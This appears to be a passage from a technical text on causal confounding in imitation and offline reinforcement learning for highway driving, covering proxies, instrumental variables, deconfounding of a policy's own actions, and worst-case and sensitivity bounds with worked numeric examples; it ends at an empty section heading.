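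Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDrive*, divide driving into the path a car would take on an empty road and the adjustments it makes for traffic. They write the empty-road path as the result of do(no surrounding vehicles), which is a meaningful intervention, although it acts on the other cars rather than on the car's own action. They construct this path using rules based on the route, the map, the speed limit and the car's current speed, rather than estimating it from data, and describe this as a modelling assumption. Real drivers on an empty road cut corners and exceed the limit, so the constructed path can differ from the intervention's true result. Recordings of people driving on empty roads would give a rough check.

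A second network then learns the difference between this path and the recorded one. It learns by ordinary imitation, with all the usual problems, and it handles every reaction to other vehicles. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings, the empty-road path alone scored 78.7 out of 100. Adding the imitation network raised the score to 89.9, and a final step that picks the best of several candidate paths raised it to 91.2, the same as DiffusionDriveV2, the strongest earlier system in the comparison. On a stricter version of the score, CausalDrive led DiffusionDriveV2 by 2.0 points overall, and by 9.9 points in scenes where the driver departed far from the empty-road path (82.3 against 72.4). Dividing the task clearly helps, but we can't tell from these scores whether the network responds to the right causes. In NAVSIM the other vehicles don't react to the car, and on the stricter version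 a simple network that receives only the car's own status, with no view of the road, scores 64.0, compared with 86.0 for CausalDrive.

An engineer can test for reliance on past motion more directly, because any input to a trained network can be changed. The engineer keeps the traffic in a scene the same, changes only the recorded history of the car's own braking, and compares the resulting plans. A small difference may be justified, since a car that is already braking needs to continue smoothly. But if the plan switches from stopping to driving on while a stationary car blocks the lane, the network is copying the car's past motion.

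## Replacing the missing information with proxies, instruments or better sensors

Changing a trained network's inputs can reveal which of them it relies on, but it can't recover information about an indicator light that the camera missed. If no set of recorded inputs blocks the path through a hidden cause, the learner may still be able to correct for it using *proxies*, recorded variables that carry noisy information about the hidden cause, or an *instrument*, a variable that shifts the action for reasons unrelated to that cause. If the hidden condition lasts, as ice does, the policy can gather evidence about it while driving. The engineer can also change the data by recording more variables or using a demonstrator whose view is restricted.

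### Two noisy signs of the same light

The earlier correction for an imperfect light detector required its error rates. A second sign of the light can replace them. In the indicator example, suppose the detector still fires in 80% of clips with the light on and 10% of the others, but nobody knows these rates. The recordings also show whether the lead car is closing in on a slow truck. This happens in 75% of clips with the light on and 25% of the others, which nobody knows either. In the 7,400 clips without braking, the learner finds:

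| Lead car | Clips | Detector fires | Merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing in on a truck | 1,950 | 300 (15.4%) | 126 (6.5%) |
| Not closing in | 5,450 | 580 (10.6%) | 138 (2.5%) |

Lead drivers signal more often behind a truck, so both percentages are higher in the top row. The detector's firing rate is 4.7 points higher and the share of merges is 3.9 points higher, so the share of merges rises by 0.83 points for each point of firing. The detector fires in 24% of all 10,000 clips, with and without braking. Extending the line from a firing rate of 10.6% to 24% raises the share of merges from 2.5% to 13.6%, which is the true chance of a merge if the car never brakes.

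With more than two values per variable, the line becomes a matrix equation:

P(y | do(a)) = P(y | Z, a) × P(W | Z, a)⁻¹ × P(W)

Here W is the detector's reading and Z is the presence of the truck. The equation requires that, for a given state of the light, the reading depends on neither the truck nor the driver's action, and the truck doesn't affect merging. The truck's presence must also carry enough information about the light for the matrix to have an inverse.

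The assumption about merging is doubtful, because a driver stuck behind a truck may pull out without signalling. Suppose that with the light off, 5% of lead cars merge when closing in on a truck and 1% otherwise. The overall figure is still 2%, but the method now gives 23% instead of 13.6%. Two lamp detectors would avoid this problem, but not if they use the same video frames, since sunlight that causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the other. Detectors using cameras at different angles would work better. The estimate is also noisy even when the assumptions hold. With 10,000 clips, its standard error is about 2 percentage points, roughly three times what it would be if the footage showed the light.

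Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, consider a hidden context that the expert can see, such as a patient's frailty, and use the previous and current recorded observations as the two proxies. A chain of matrices, one for each step, converts the recorded reward frequencies into those a new policy would get. The context has to persist, because if it changed at random at every step, the previous observation would reveal nothing about the current context. On a highway, grip might therefore qualify as such a context, but a brief tap on the brakes by the lead driver wouldn't.

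The method corrects only the rewards. It fits its model of what happens next directly to the recordings, so the model still reflects the contexts in which the expert chose each action. In the indicator example, the dangerous error is about what the lead car does next, which the method doesn't correct.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos tested the method on simulated intensive-care patients, not on driving. The resulting policy scored about 1.4% higher than one learned without the correction, and the model's multi-step predictions were more accurate. But the patients have four observable severity levels and two hidden risk profiles, which makes eight states. The proof requires an invertible matrix, which four possible observations can't provide for eight states, so the simulation doesn't directly test the theorem.

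### Chance variation in the action

An instrument makes it possible to estimate an effect without measuring the hidden cause at all. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, give the three standard conditions:

- The instrument is independent of the hidden cause.
- It affects the outcome only through the action.
- It does shift the action.

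Suppose a researcher equips cars with a device that prompts the driver to brake harder whenever a coin lands heads. The lead car's deceleration, U, is hidden and has a variance of 1. The driver brakes at half that rate, plus 1 m/s² when prompted. If both cars start at the same speed and brake steadily for two seconds, the gap changes by 2A − 2U metres, where A is the driver's deceleration. The true effect of braking 1 m/s² harder is therefore 2 more metres of gap.

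An ordinary regression of the gap on A gives an effect of 0. Drivers brake harder when the lead car does, and in this example the two influences on the gap cancel out exactly. *Two-stage regression* finds the right answer:

1. Regress the driver's deceleration on the prompt. Prompted drivers brake 1 m/s² harder on average.
2. Regress the gap on the deceleration predicted in stage 1. Prompted drivers end up with 2 metres more gap, so the effect is 2/1 = 2.

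The stage 1 prediction varies only with the coin toss, so it is unrelated to the lead car's braking. In a linear model with one instrument Z, the two stages together reduce to cov(Z, Y) / cov(Z, A).

A weak instrument is risky because we divide by the shift in the action to get the estimate. If the prompt changed braking by only 0.1 m/s² but also added 0.2 metres of gap in some other way, the estimate would be (0.2 + 0.2) / 0.1 = 4, twice the true effect.

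*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to sequences of decisions. The method needs a new instrument value at every step, with no direct effect on the reward or on later states. It also assumes that hidden causes do not carry over from one step to the next, so it does not cover a wet road or a lead driver's lasting plan to change lanes. The numerical test uses simulated records of kidney-transplant patients.

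### Looking for an instrument on the road

In a thesis on learning from confounded data, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) gives fuel prices as an instrument for the effect of air fares on ticket sales. Fuel prices change the fares but not how much people want to fly. Highway candidates are harder to defend:

| Candidate | Why it shifts braking | Problem |
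|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | Drivers slow down to save fuel | The surrounding drivers slow down too |
| Speed-limit sign | Drivers slow down to obey it | The lead car slows down too, and operators may lower the limit because of congestion |
| Rain | Drivers brake earlier | It reduces grip, which changes the gap directly |
| Car following too closely | The driver brakes more gently | It is more common in dense traffic, where lead cars also brake more |
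| Random prompt to the driver | A coin toss decides | Someone has to run the experiment |

Nothing in highD or NGSIM is a convincing instrument for the effect of braking, because most things that influence one driver also influence the others nearby, whose behaviour is the outcome. Conditioning on recorded traffic density might make the closely following car a valid instrument, but only if density explains the whole connection between that car and the lead car's braking.

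### Past situations as instruments

A learner that copies drivers can use instruments differently, with the recorded situation in place of the action in the regression and the driver's action in place of the outcome. The goal is to estimate what the driver would do if someone placed the car in a given situation.

Swamy and colleagues consider noise that disturbs several actions in a row, such as persistent wind or sticky brakes. Suppose a driver corrects half of the car's offset from the lane centre at each step, and each gust disturbs two successive steering actions. A gust that pushes the car to the left also pushes the next steering action to the left, so the driver seems to correct the offset less than intended. If the gusts are independent and equally strong on average, an ordinary regression gives a correction of a quarter of the offset instead of half. A clone that steered this way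 in the same wind would have twice the driver's variance in lane position.

The offset one step earlier can serve as an instrument because it influences the current offset but came before the gust that disturbs both the current offset and the current action. Predicting the current offset from the earlier one, then regressing the action on that prediction, recovers the correct coefficient of one half.

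Neural networks can do the same for nonlinear policies. The researchers have two algorithms for this, DoubIL and ResiduIL. DoubIL first trains an ordinary clone and runs it in a simulator for one step from each recorded past state. It then learns to predict the recorded next action from the simulated state, which contains a new gust instead of the recorded one. ResiduIL needs only the recordings. One network learns to detect errors in the policy's actions that it can predict from the past state, while the policy learns to eliminate them.

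Both algorithms beat behaviour cloning on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated robots, all with artificially added noise. With enough data, they nearly matched the expert on the robots. Swamy and colleagues also prove that, in each state, the clone's action differs from the corrected policy's action by the average hidden noise. If the instrument is valid, a large difference in a large dataset is therefore a warning sign of hidden noise.

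This method treats the hidden disturbance as something to remove, but a learner should copy the driver's reaction to a brake light. Shao and colleagues separate the two by writing the recorded action as

aₜ = π(sₜ, oₜ) + noiseₜ

where sₜ is the recorded situation and oₜ is what only the driver could see. They assume that noise becomes independent after k steps. The history up to k steps ago then serves as the instrument, and the learner looks for a policy whose errors this older history can't predict. To do this, it trains one model to generate the most recent k steps from the older history, and then trains the policy on the generated steps. The policy uses history to guess what the driver saw.

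The algorithm did best in a simulated ticket-pricing task and on three simulated robots whose target speed only the expert knew. In the pricing task, cloning did little better than acting at random, with or without history. The algorithm's advantage over ResiduIL had almost disappeared by k = 20, because history from 20 steps earlier revealed little about a condition that changed roughly every 30 steps. At highD's 25 frames per second, even a one-second distraction requires k to be at least 25, and a history that ends a second ago can't reveal that a brake light has just come on.

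Shao and colleagues say that k generally can't be verified from data, though tests can check some of its implications. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to find a suitable past state automatically. They give driver distraction that spans several traffic interactions as an example of longer-lasting noise. When they extended the noise from two successive actions to three, the algorithms of Swamy and colleagues did much worse. Their search works as follows:

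1. Pick a past state as the candidate instrument.
2. Use it to fit a policy, and subtract the policy's predictions from the recorded actions.
3. Test whether the remaining errors are independent of the candidate.
4. Accept the candidate if they are. Otherwise, try another.

If the relationships are linear and the noise follows a normal distribution, every candidate passes the test, even an invalid one. The fitting step makes the errors uncorrelated with the candidate, and jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. The search therefore could not rule out any candidate in the gust example if the gusts were normally distributed. In a small dataset, the test may also fail to detect a real dependence, and the search would then accept a state that is too recent. Zeng and colleagues tested the method on the same kinds of tasks as Swamy and colleagues did, so none of the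 research on past states as instruments includes a driving experiment.

### Conditions that last a whole trip

Past states don't work as instruments for a condition that lasts the whole trip, because every earlier state reflects it. But evidence of a lasting condition accumulates over time, and a policy with access to history can use it.

In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) describe drivers who have heard a forecast of ice and slow down even where they can't see any. In the recordings, driving fast is therefore evidence of a dry road. A cloned policy that takes its own history as an input learns this connection, so when it drives fast, it infers that the road is dry, even though it has no access to the forecast. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call such an inference a delusion, because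 the policy wrongly treats its own actions as evidence about the task.

Suppose 20% of trips are icy, and drivers choose to go fast in 5% of decisions on ice and 90% on dry roads. At high speed, the wheels slip in 60% of cases on ice and 5% on dry roads. (These numbers are invented.) The clone drives fast once and the wheels slip. It updates the odds of ice by multiplying them by two factors:

- Wheel slip: 0.60 / 0.05 = 12
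- Its own choice to drive fast: 0.05 / 0.90 = 1/18

The odds of ice start at 1 to 4 and fall to 1 to 6, so the clone's estimated chance of ice falls from 20% to 14%. If it drives fast and the wheels slip again, the estimate falls to 10%. Each further slip raises the clone's estimated chance that the road is dry.

The correct calculation treats the policy's past actions as interventions, so it leaves out the factor for the choice:

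P(ice | do(past actions), states) ∝ P(ice) × Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, ice)

This gives a 75% chance of ice after one slip and 97% after two. The policy then combines what drivers would do with and without ice, weighted by these probabilities.

The formula still includes the actions because a small drop in speed suggests ice only if the driver braked hard.

Other drivers' choices can be evidence of something the car's own sensors miss. In *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, Swamy (2022) gives the example of a car that fails to detect a stop sign but can infer that it should slow down because all the cars around it do. A highway policy could infer ice in the same way, as long as it accounts for drivers who slowed down only because its own car did. It could also estimate how cautious or aggressive a neighbouring driver is from how that driver has responded to earlier merges.

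Vuorio and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a choice between five slot-machine arms. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The best arm pays out on three-quarters of pulls, and the others on a quarter. A clone of the expert picks its first arm at random and then tends to repeat that choice, because it treats its own pull as if the expert had made it. This multiplies the odds that the chosen arm, rather than any given alternative, is the best by six. A pull that pays nothing only divides them by three, so the odds still double. The corrected policy learns from the payouts and approaches the expert's behaviour.

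Learning the corrected policy requires a way to separate the drivers' choices from what happens on the road in response. Ortega and colleagues use a teacher who says what the right action would have been in the situations the learner reaches. The filmed drivers can't do this. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone are enough if there are infinitely many, each is infinitely long, and every combination of state and action keeps recurring in each one. The highD dataset doesn't meet these conditions, since it records each vehicle for only seconds.

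The practical method therefore lets the learner explore. The learner collects data with its own policy, trains a network to infer the hidden condition from that data, and uses the network to label the expert's recordings. It then trains a policy to copy the expert given the inferred condition. The method outperformed cloning and inverse reinforcement learning in simulated control problems, but the icy road is only an illustration. A car can't safely explore ice at highway speed, and even the corrected policy may need many steps to recognise the condition. Gently testing the brakes on an empty stretch would reveal ice sooner, but the method doesn't cover such cautious exploration.

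### Recording the lights

The direct solution for indicator and brake lights is to record them. This removes the hidden cause if the recordings include whatever the driver reacted to and the deployed car can also detect it.

Instrumented cars can log their own lights without a detector. The Gothenburg data that Jokhio and colleagues used record when each driver signalled. Learning how other drivers respond to a signal also requires a rear-facing sensor to track the vehicle behind. Learning how the car's own driver responds to other cars' lights requires a forward camera and either a detector or hand-made labels. Instrumented cars provide data on fewer vehicles, and people may drive differently when they know they are being recorded.

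A longer lens on the drone's camera could reduce highD's scale from 10 centimetres per pixel to 2.5, but the same image sensor would then cover about 105 metres of road instead of 420, a distance a car at 120 km/h crosses in just over three seconds. Recording a whole lane change would take several drones or a sensor with many more pixels. The camera would also need an angle from which it can see the lamps, and from there vehicles could again hide one another.

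### Learning from a demonstrator who sees less

The information gap also closes if the demonstrator has no more information than the learner. In the indicator example, drivers who see the light lose 3.9 per approach on average, while a clone that can't see it loses 11.4. A demonstrator who also couldn't see the light would do best by always braking, which loses 5. The clone could copy that exactly, so it would do better learning from this demonstrator than from the drivers who see the light, even though they drive better.

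Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, apply this idea in the CARLA driving simulator, which makes theirs the only method in this group with a driving test. The usual demonstrator in CARLA is a program that knows the exact position and speed of every vehicle, including those hidden from view. The learner has to copy it using cameras and a laser scanner. The researchers changed the program so that it:

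- ignores vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights that the learner's cameras can't see, allowing for weather and darkness;
- brakes near visible hazards instead of relying on precise predictions of collisions;
- drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain;
- leaves more room for oncoming traffic when turning at junctions.

They then trained the same network on equal amounts of data from each program. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

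| Demonstrator | Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (routes of about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| Restricted program | 34.05 | 84.94 |

The restricted program drives about as well as the original on these benchmarks, so the learner didn't improve because its demonstrator scored higher. The learner's gain is large on long routes and small on short ones. But the researchers reported the combined effect of all the changes, and several of those changes make the program more cautious as well as less informed, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from hiding information.

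Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the approach works with human demonstrators. Nobody can ask motorists to ignore brake lights, but volunteers in a driving simulator could follow cars whose lights don't work. The volunteers would probably keep longer gaps than people on a real motorway, and a policy trained on their driving would do the same, even in a car whose cameras can detect the lights.

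## Learning from footage scored with rewards

An engineer who wants a policy to drive better than the people in the footage can give each recorded moment a reward and train the policy to maximize the total. Offline reinforcement learning does this with a fixed dataset. The learner has to predict the rewards its own actions would bring, so it needs to estimate the effects of actions, and a hidden common cause of the recorded actions and rewards can again mislead it.

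### Turning trajectories into rewards

The learner needs the footage as a list of *transitions*, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. Lee, Eom and Kwon (2024), in *AD4RL*, made about a million of them from NGSIM's recordings of US 101. The situation contains the car's speed, the distances and relative speeds of the nearest cars in each visible lane, and how busy the lanes are. The action is an acceleration and, if the driver changed lanes, a direction. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

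- **Speed:** rises to 1 at the desired speed, then falls to 0 at the speed limit and below 0 beyond it.
- **Lane change:** the space that the car gained or lost by changing lanes.
- **Gap ahead:** 0 if the gap is at least the safe distance, otherwise 1 − (safe distance / gap)².
- **Gap behind:** the same calculation for the car behind, but only during a lane change.
- **Accident:** −1, usually with the largest weight.

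With a safe distance of 30 metres, a gap of 20 metres scores −1.25 and a gap of 10 metres scores −8. The reward has no term for comfort. An engineer could add a penalty for hard braking, but NGSIM's noisy accelerations would then make many smooth drives look rough. Ordinary footage contains few or no crashes, so the learner must learn caution mostly from the gap terms.

A reward covers one moment, but braking matters mostly for what happens later. The *Bellman equation* connects the two:

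Q(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and choosing the best actions afterwards. It equals the immediate reward r plus γ times the value of the best action in the next situation s′, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. The learner starts with rough guesses for Q and repeatedly adjusts them until the two sides of this equation match.

Suppose a car keeps its speed for three steps behind a slowing car and earns rewards of 1, 1 and −10, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The last step has a value of −10, the one before it 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, and the first 1 + 0.9 × (−8) = −6.2. The final penalty makes the first step's value negative, even though that step's own reward is positive. Errors in the values of later steps carry back to earlier steps in the same way.

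Lee and colleagues trained seven methods on the US 101 data and tested the policies in a traffic simulator. Behaviour cloning scored lowest, at 1,202. The best method, which keeps the policy close to recorded actions while maximising reward, scored 1,502. The researchers used a simulator because they consider existing ways of evaluating a policy from recordings too unreliable. But the simulated traffic consists of programmed vehicles with target speeds taken from the footage, so a policy that misjudges what real drivers do after signalling wouldn't necessarily score lower.

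Other highway studies avoid the problem of hidden causes by using different data. *Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a policy on random driving in a simulator, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Safety and Exploration Enhancement* (2021) trains one on the stored experience of an artificial agent. Neither the random driver nor the agent reacts to lights that the data omit. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) uses highD to model human drivers, but trains its reinforcement-learning agents in a simulator. None of these studies tests whether a hidden cause biased the learned values.

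### Where the hidden cause enters

A *confounded Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with a hidden cause added. At each step, something unrecorded, U, can affect the driver's action, the reward and the next situation:

- Aₜ = f_A(Sₜ, Uₜ)
- Rₜ = f_R(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)
- Sₜ₊₁ = f_S(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)

The learner's policy replaces the line for A and can use only S. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting bias in the reward as the difference between two averages:

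- E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s, a)
- E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s)

The recordings give the average on the first line, but the learner needs the average on the second. In the indicator-light example, the two averages for not braking are −3.6 and −13.6. If we replace R with the next situation, the predicted traffic is biased in the same way.

The rule of Lee and colleagues scores the next situation, such as the gap that remains after the action. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) points out that a hidden cause can then affect the reward through the next situation, even though the scoring rule is known exactly. For example, a learner given the exact penalty for being cut off can still be wrong about how often it will happen.

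The Bellman equation passes this error on to earlier decisions. Suppose a car behind a truck can either stay there, for a reward of −4 because of lost time, or pull into the fast lane and meet the situation in the example. The learner estimates that it can then drive on without braking for a reward of −3.6, so it pulls out. In reality, driving on yields −13.6, and even the best choice in the fast lane yields −5. The learner should have stayed behind the truck, and it makes this mistake even though its data on trucks is correct.

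The model is also limited because it usually draws U independently at each step, while hidden causes on a road can persist. A wet surface can last for a whole trip, and at ten decisions a second, even an indicator that flashes for three seconds lasts 30 steps.

### Why ordinary pessimism doesn't help

Offline reinforcement learning already has a problem with actions that are rare in the data. With few examples, the learner will overestimate the values of some of these actions by chance, and the maximum in the Bellman equation selects those overestimates. Many methods therefore estimate values pessimistically. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), for example, lowers the estimated value of actions that are poorly represented in the data.

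Penalising rare actions, like Henaff and colleagues' uncertainty penalty, protects against covariate shift but not against a hidden cause. In the indicator example, the learner's mistake is failing to brake. Not braking makes up 74% of the data, so the penalty will fall on braking.

A pessimistic learner that allows for sampling error does no better. With 7,400 clips, the standard error of the merge probability without braking is about 0.002. The upper end of a 95% interval is 0.040, which makes the penalty for not braking 4.0, still below the penalty of 5 for braking.

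*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes the claim that the data give a precise estimate under a model from the claim that the model is strong enough to recover the effect of an intervention. Pessimism about sampling error concerns only precision.

### Reweighting the recorded transitions

*Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (Zhu, Yu and Zhang, 2022) includes an experiment that shows how badly CQL can do when the data have a hidden cause. A person sits at the end of a large pendulum and tries to swing it upright. When frightened or bored, the person often chooses a bad action, and the environment then adds a reward as encouragement. The learner doesn't see the emotions, so the added reward makes bad actions look good.

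Their correction uses a second recorded variable. The pendulum's controller sometimes fails and carries out a random action, and the recordings contain both the action a that the person chose and the action m that the machine carried out. This makes the front-door formula usable, and the researchers turn it into a weight for each transition:

weight = Σₐ′ P(s′, r | m, a′, s) × P(a′ | s) / P(s′, r | m, a, s)

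The denominator of the weight is the probability of the result given the person's choice and the machine's action. The numerator averages this probability over the choices the person might have made, which removes the information that the choice carries about the person's mood. A result that is more common in the recordings than it would be under an intervention gets a weight below 1. The learner multiplies its error on each transition by this weight, or resamples the dataset in proportion to the weights, and otherwise trains as usual.

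In one setting, the frightened or bored person chose badly 70% of the time. Plain CQL scored −236, reweighted CQL 114 and resampled CQL 154. At 90%, the scores were −553, 59 and 101. Reweighted CQL beat plain CQL in all 16 settings of this task, and resampled CQL beat it in 15.

On a highway, a could be how far the driver presses the brake pedal and m the car's deceleration. highD and NGSIM record only the deceleration, though an instrumented car could log both. The method also requires every combination of choice and result to occur, including cases where the driver brakes and the car doesn't slow down. Zhu and colleagues got such cases from a controller that failed 10% or 20% of the time, a rate that would be unacceptable in a real car. A wet road would break another assumption, because it affects how the car responds to the pedal.

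### Bounds that need no extra variable

Without such a variable, proxies or an instrument, the learner can still fall back on the worst-case range from earlier, which puts the merge probability without braking between 0.026 and 0.286. For any outcome and action, the range is:

P(outcome, a) ≤ P(outcome | do(a)) ≤ P(outcome, a) + 1 − P(a)

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* calls such limits *causal bounds* and credits them to work by Manski and Robins around 1990. These bounds hold no matter what the hidden cause is or how strongly it acts.

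The same calculation for braking gives a merge probability between 0.146 and 0.886. Braking could lower the chance of a merge by as much as 14 percentage points or raise it by as much as 86 (the true effect is a rise of 4). With two actions, the range for the difference always spans 100 percentage points and includes zero, so these bounds can never show which action makes an outcome more likely. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) reject them for this reason as too conservative for comparing actions.

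The bounds can still support a decision if the engineer adds a rule for choosing between actions, such as taking the one with the smallest worst-case penalty. In the example, the penalty for braking is 5 whatever the lead car does, while the penalty for not braking could be as high as 28.6. A car following this rule therefore brakes, which happens to be the right choice in this case.

### Worst cases in the Bellman equation

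Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the bounds to sequences. Let L(s, a) be a lower limit on the value of an action:

L(s, a) = P(a | s) × E[r + γ maxₐ′ L(s′, a′) | s, a] + (1 − P(a | s)) × [r_min + γ min_s′ maxₐ′ L(s′, a′)]

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary Bellman update, weighted by how often the demonstrator took the action being evaluated. The rest covers the cases where the demonstrator did something else, for which the learner assumes that the action being evaluated would have earned the lowest possible reward, r_min, and led to the worst situation.

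With r_min = −100 and only one decision, the limit for not braking in the indicator example is 0.74 × (−3.6) + 0.26 × (−100) = −28.6, as before, and the limit for braking is 0.26 × (−5) + 0.74 × (−100) = −75.3. A car that applied the equation literally would therefore not brake. The equation uses the same r_min for every action and gives it more weight for actions that drivers took less often, so the learner again penalises rare actions. An engineer who wrote the scoring rule can fix this by giving each action its own lowest reward. For braking that is −5, and the worst-case car then brakes.

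Li and colleagues tested a neural-network version on 12 Atari games with part of the screen hidden from the learner. A demonstrator that saw the whole screen supplied the data. In Pong, the demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. A learner that can't see the opponent therefore rates shots to the centre highly in general. The table compares the causal version with two ordinary deep Q-networks (DQNs), one trained on the same demonstrations and the other trained by playing the game with the same part of the screen hidden.

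| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, demonstrations | DQN, own practice | Causal DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 752 | 289 | 7,327 |
| Mean of 12 games (demonstrator = 1, random play = 0) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.04 |

The improvement is very large, but hidden causes probably explain only part of it. A network that chooses its own actions has no hidden cause in its data, yet it failed almost as completely. Li and colleagues note that it starts to learn after about three million steps, and they stopped training at one million. The causal version may have gained mainly because its equation favours the demonstrator's usual actions, and the demonstrator was very good. A comparison with behaviour cloning or CQL would help to settle this, but the main results include neither.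 The opponent's position also persists from frame to frame, so the games don't meet the assumption that U is new at each step.

### An optimistic bound to guide practice

A learner that can practise has a use for the upper limit too. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, calculate the highest value that each situation could have, by assuming the best possible result wherever the demonstrator chose another action. They call this value φ and add it to the reward during live training:

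r′ = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

The learner gets a bonus for moving to a situation that the recordings suggest could be good. If γ is 1, the bonuses along any route add up to φ at the end minus φ at the start, so no detour can collect extra reward. A poor estimate of φ can slow the learner down, but the policy that is best with the bonuses is still best without them. This makes the bonuses a much safer use of confounded recordings than acting on the recordings directly.

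The researchers removed one or more measurements from simulated robots, such as a joint angle, and compared methods on 18 tasks. The baseline practised without any bonuses. A one-legged robot that couldn't sense its thigh angle scored 1,450 with the baseline, 1,096 with bonuses from CQL and 2,762 with the causal bonuses. Scores varied a lot between runs, so differences on single tasks are uncertain. Across all tasks, relative to a baseline of 1:

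| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses from CQL | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Bonuses from a learned reward | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| No bonuses, network with memory | 1.93 | 0.89 |
| Causal bonuses | 1.29 | 1.09 |

Juliani and colleagues state that CQL addresses the coverage of actions, which is a separate issue from hidden causes, and CQL's result here supports this. The network with memory has the highest mean because it did extremely well on a few tasks, probably by inferring the missing measurement from earlier ones, but it failed completely on some of the more complex robots. The causal φ isn't quite the proven upper limit, because the researchers handled continuous actions by replacing the maximum over actions with an average over the demonstrator's actions. This assumes that the demonstrator is competent.

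### Limiting how much a hidden cause can do

The widest bounds allow for hidden causes that determine the driver's action completely. *Sensitivity analysis* replaces this with a limit on their strength. In the *marginal sensitivity model*, which *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) attributes to Tan, knowing the hidden cause can change the odds of an action by at most a factor Λ. If Λ is 1, nothing is hidden, and larger values allow more bias. For the indicator example, the model gives these ranges:

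| Λ | Merge probability without braking | Cost of not braking | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 3.6 | Don't brake |
| 2 | 0.031 to 0.045 | 3.1 to 4.5 | Don't brake |
| 5 | 0.028 to 0.073 | 2.8 to 7.3 | Brake |
| 26 | 0.027 to 0.264 | 2.7 to 26.4 | Brake |
| No limit | 0.026 to 0.286 | 2.6 to 28.6 | Brake |

The row for 26 applies here because drivers in the example skip braking in 74% of all clips but in only 10% of those with the light on, which changes the odds by a factor of 26. At that value, the range is hardly narrower than with no limit. Sensitivity models help most when the hidden cause is weak, but drivers respond strongly to indicators and brake lights.

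At Λ = 2, the range is very narrow but misses the true value, 0.136, by a wide margin. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a narrow range makes an estimate trustworthy and a wide one calls for more data, but this holds only if the limit Λ is right. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* says that policymakers choose Λ from their prior beliefs, or compare the result with bounds from another method if they have them.

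It is often more useful to find how large Λ must be before the decision changes, which here is about 2.5. An engineer can tell that an indicator light can change a driver's odds of braking by more than that factor without knowing the exact strength of the hidden cause, so it isn't safe to conclude that the car needn't brake. Namkoong and colleagues use this kind of threshold to certify which comparisons between policies hold despite hidden causes.

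### How the range grows over a drive

Uncertainty about hidden causes compounds over the many decisions in a drive. One common way to evaluate a policy from recordings is to weight each recorded drive by how much more likely the new policy is than the driver to take the recorded actions. The weight is the product of one factor per decision. If a hidden cause can make each factor wrong by 10%, the weight can be wrong by a factor of 2.6 after 10 decisions and 117 after 50, which is five seconds of driving at ten decisions a second. Namkoong and colleagues prove that even slight hidden influence on every decision can cause bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the bounds become uninformative after more than a handful of decisions for any realistic limit on that influence.

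The worst-case Bellman equation has a similar difficulty. If drivers take the evaluated action 74% of the time at each step, only 5% of the calculation's weight is free of assumed disasters after ten steps. For a routine action that drivers take 99% of the time, 61% is still free of them after 50 steps. The bounds are therefore tightest for actions that nearly all drivers take, which are the actions that least need checking.

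Namkoong and colleagues get useful bounds by assuming that the hidden cause affects only one decision. In their hospital example, unrecorded facts influence whether a patient first gets antibiotics, and the staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. A lane change might fit if an unrecorded signal decides whether the driver starts it and the visible gaps guide the driver's later decisions. Car-following fits badly because the driver keeps watching the brake lights, which can affect one decision after another.

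*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds a policy's long-run value instead. It uses how often a car following the policy would be in each situation over an endless drive, which avoids the growing product. The paper tests this approach on a small grid world. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the approach requires a hidden cause that doesn't depend on its own past values.

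### The price of caution

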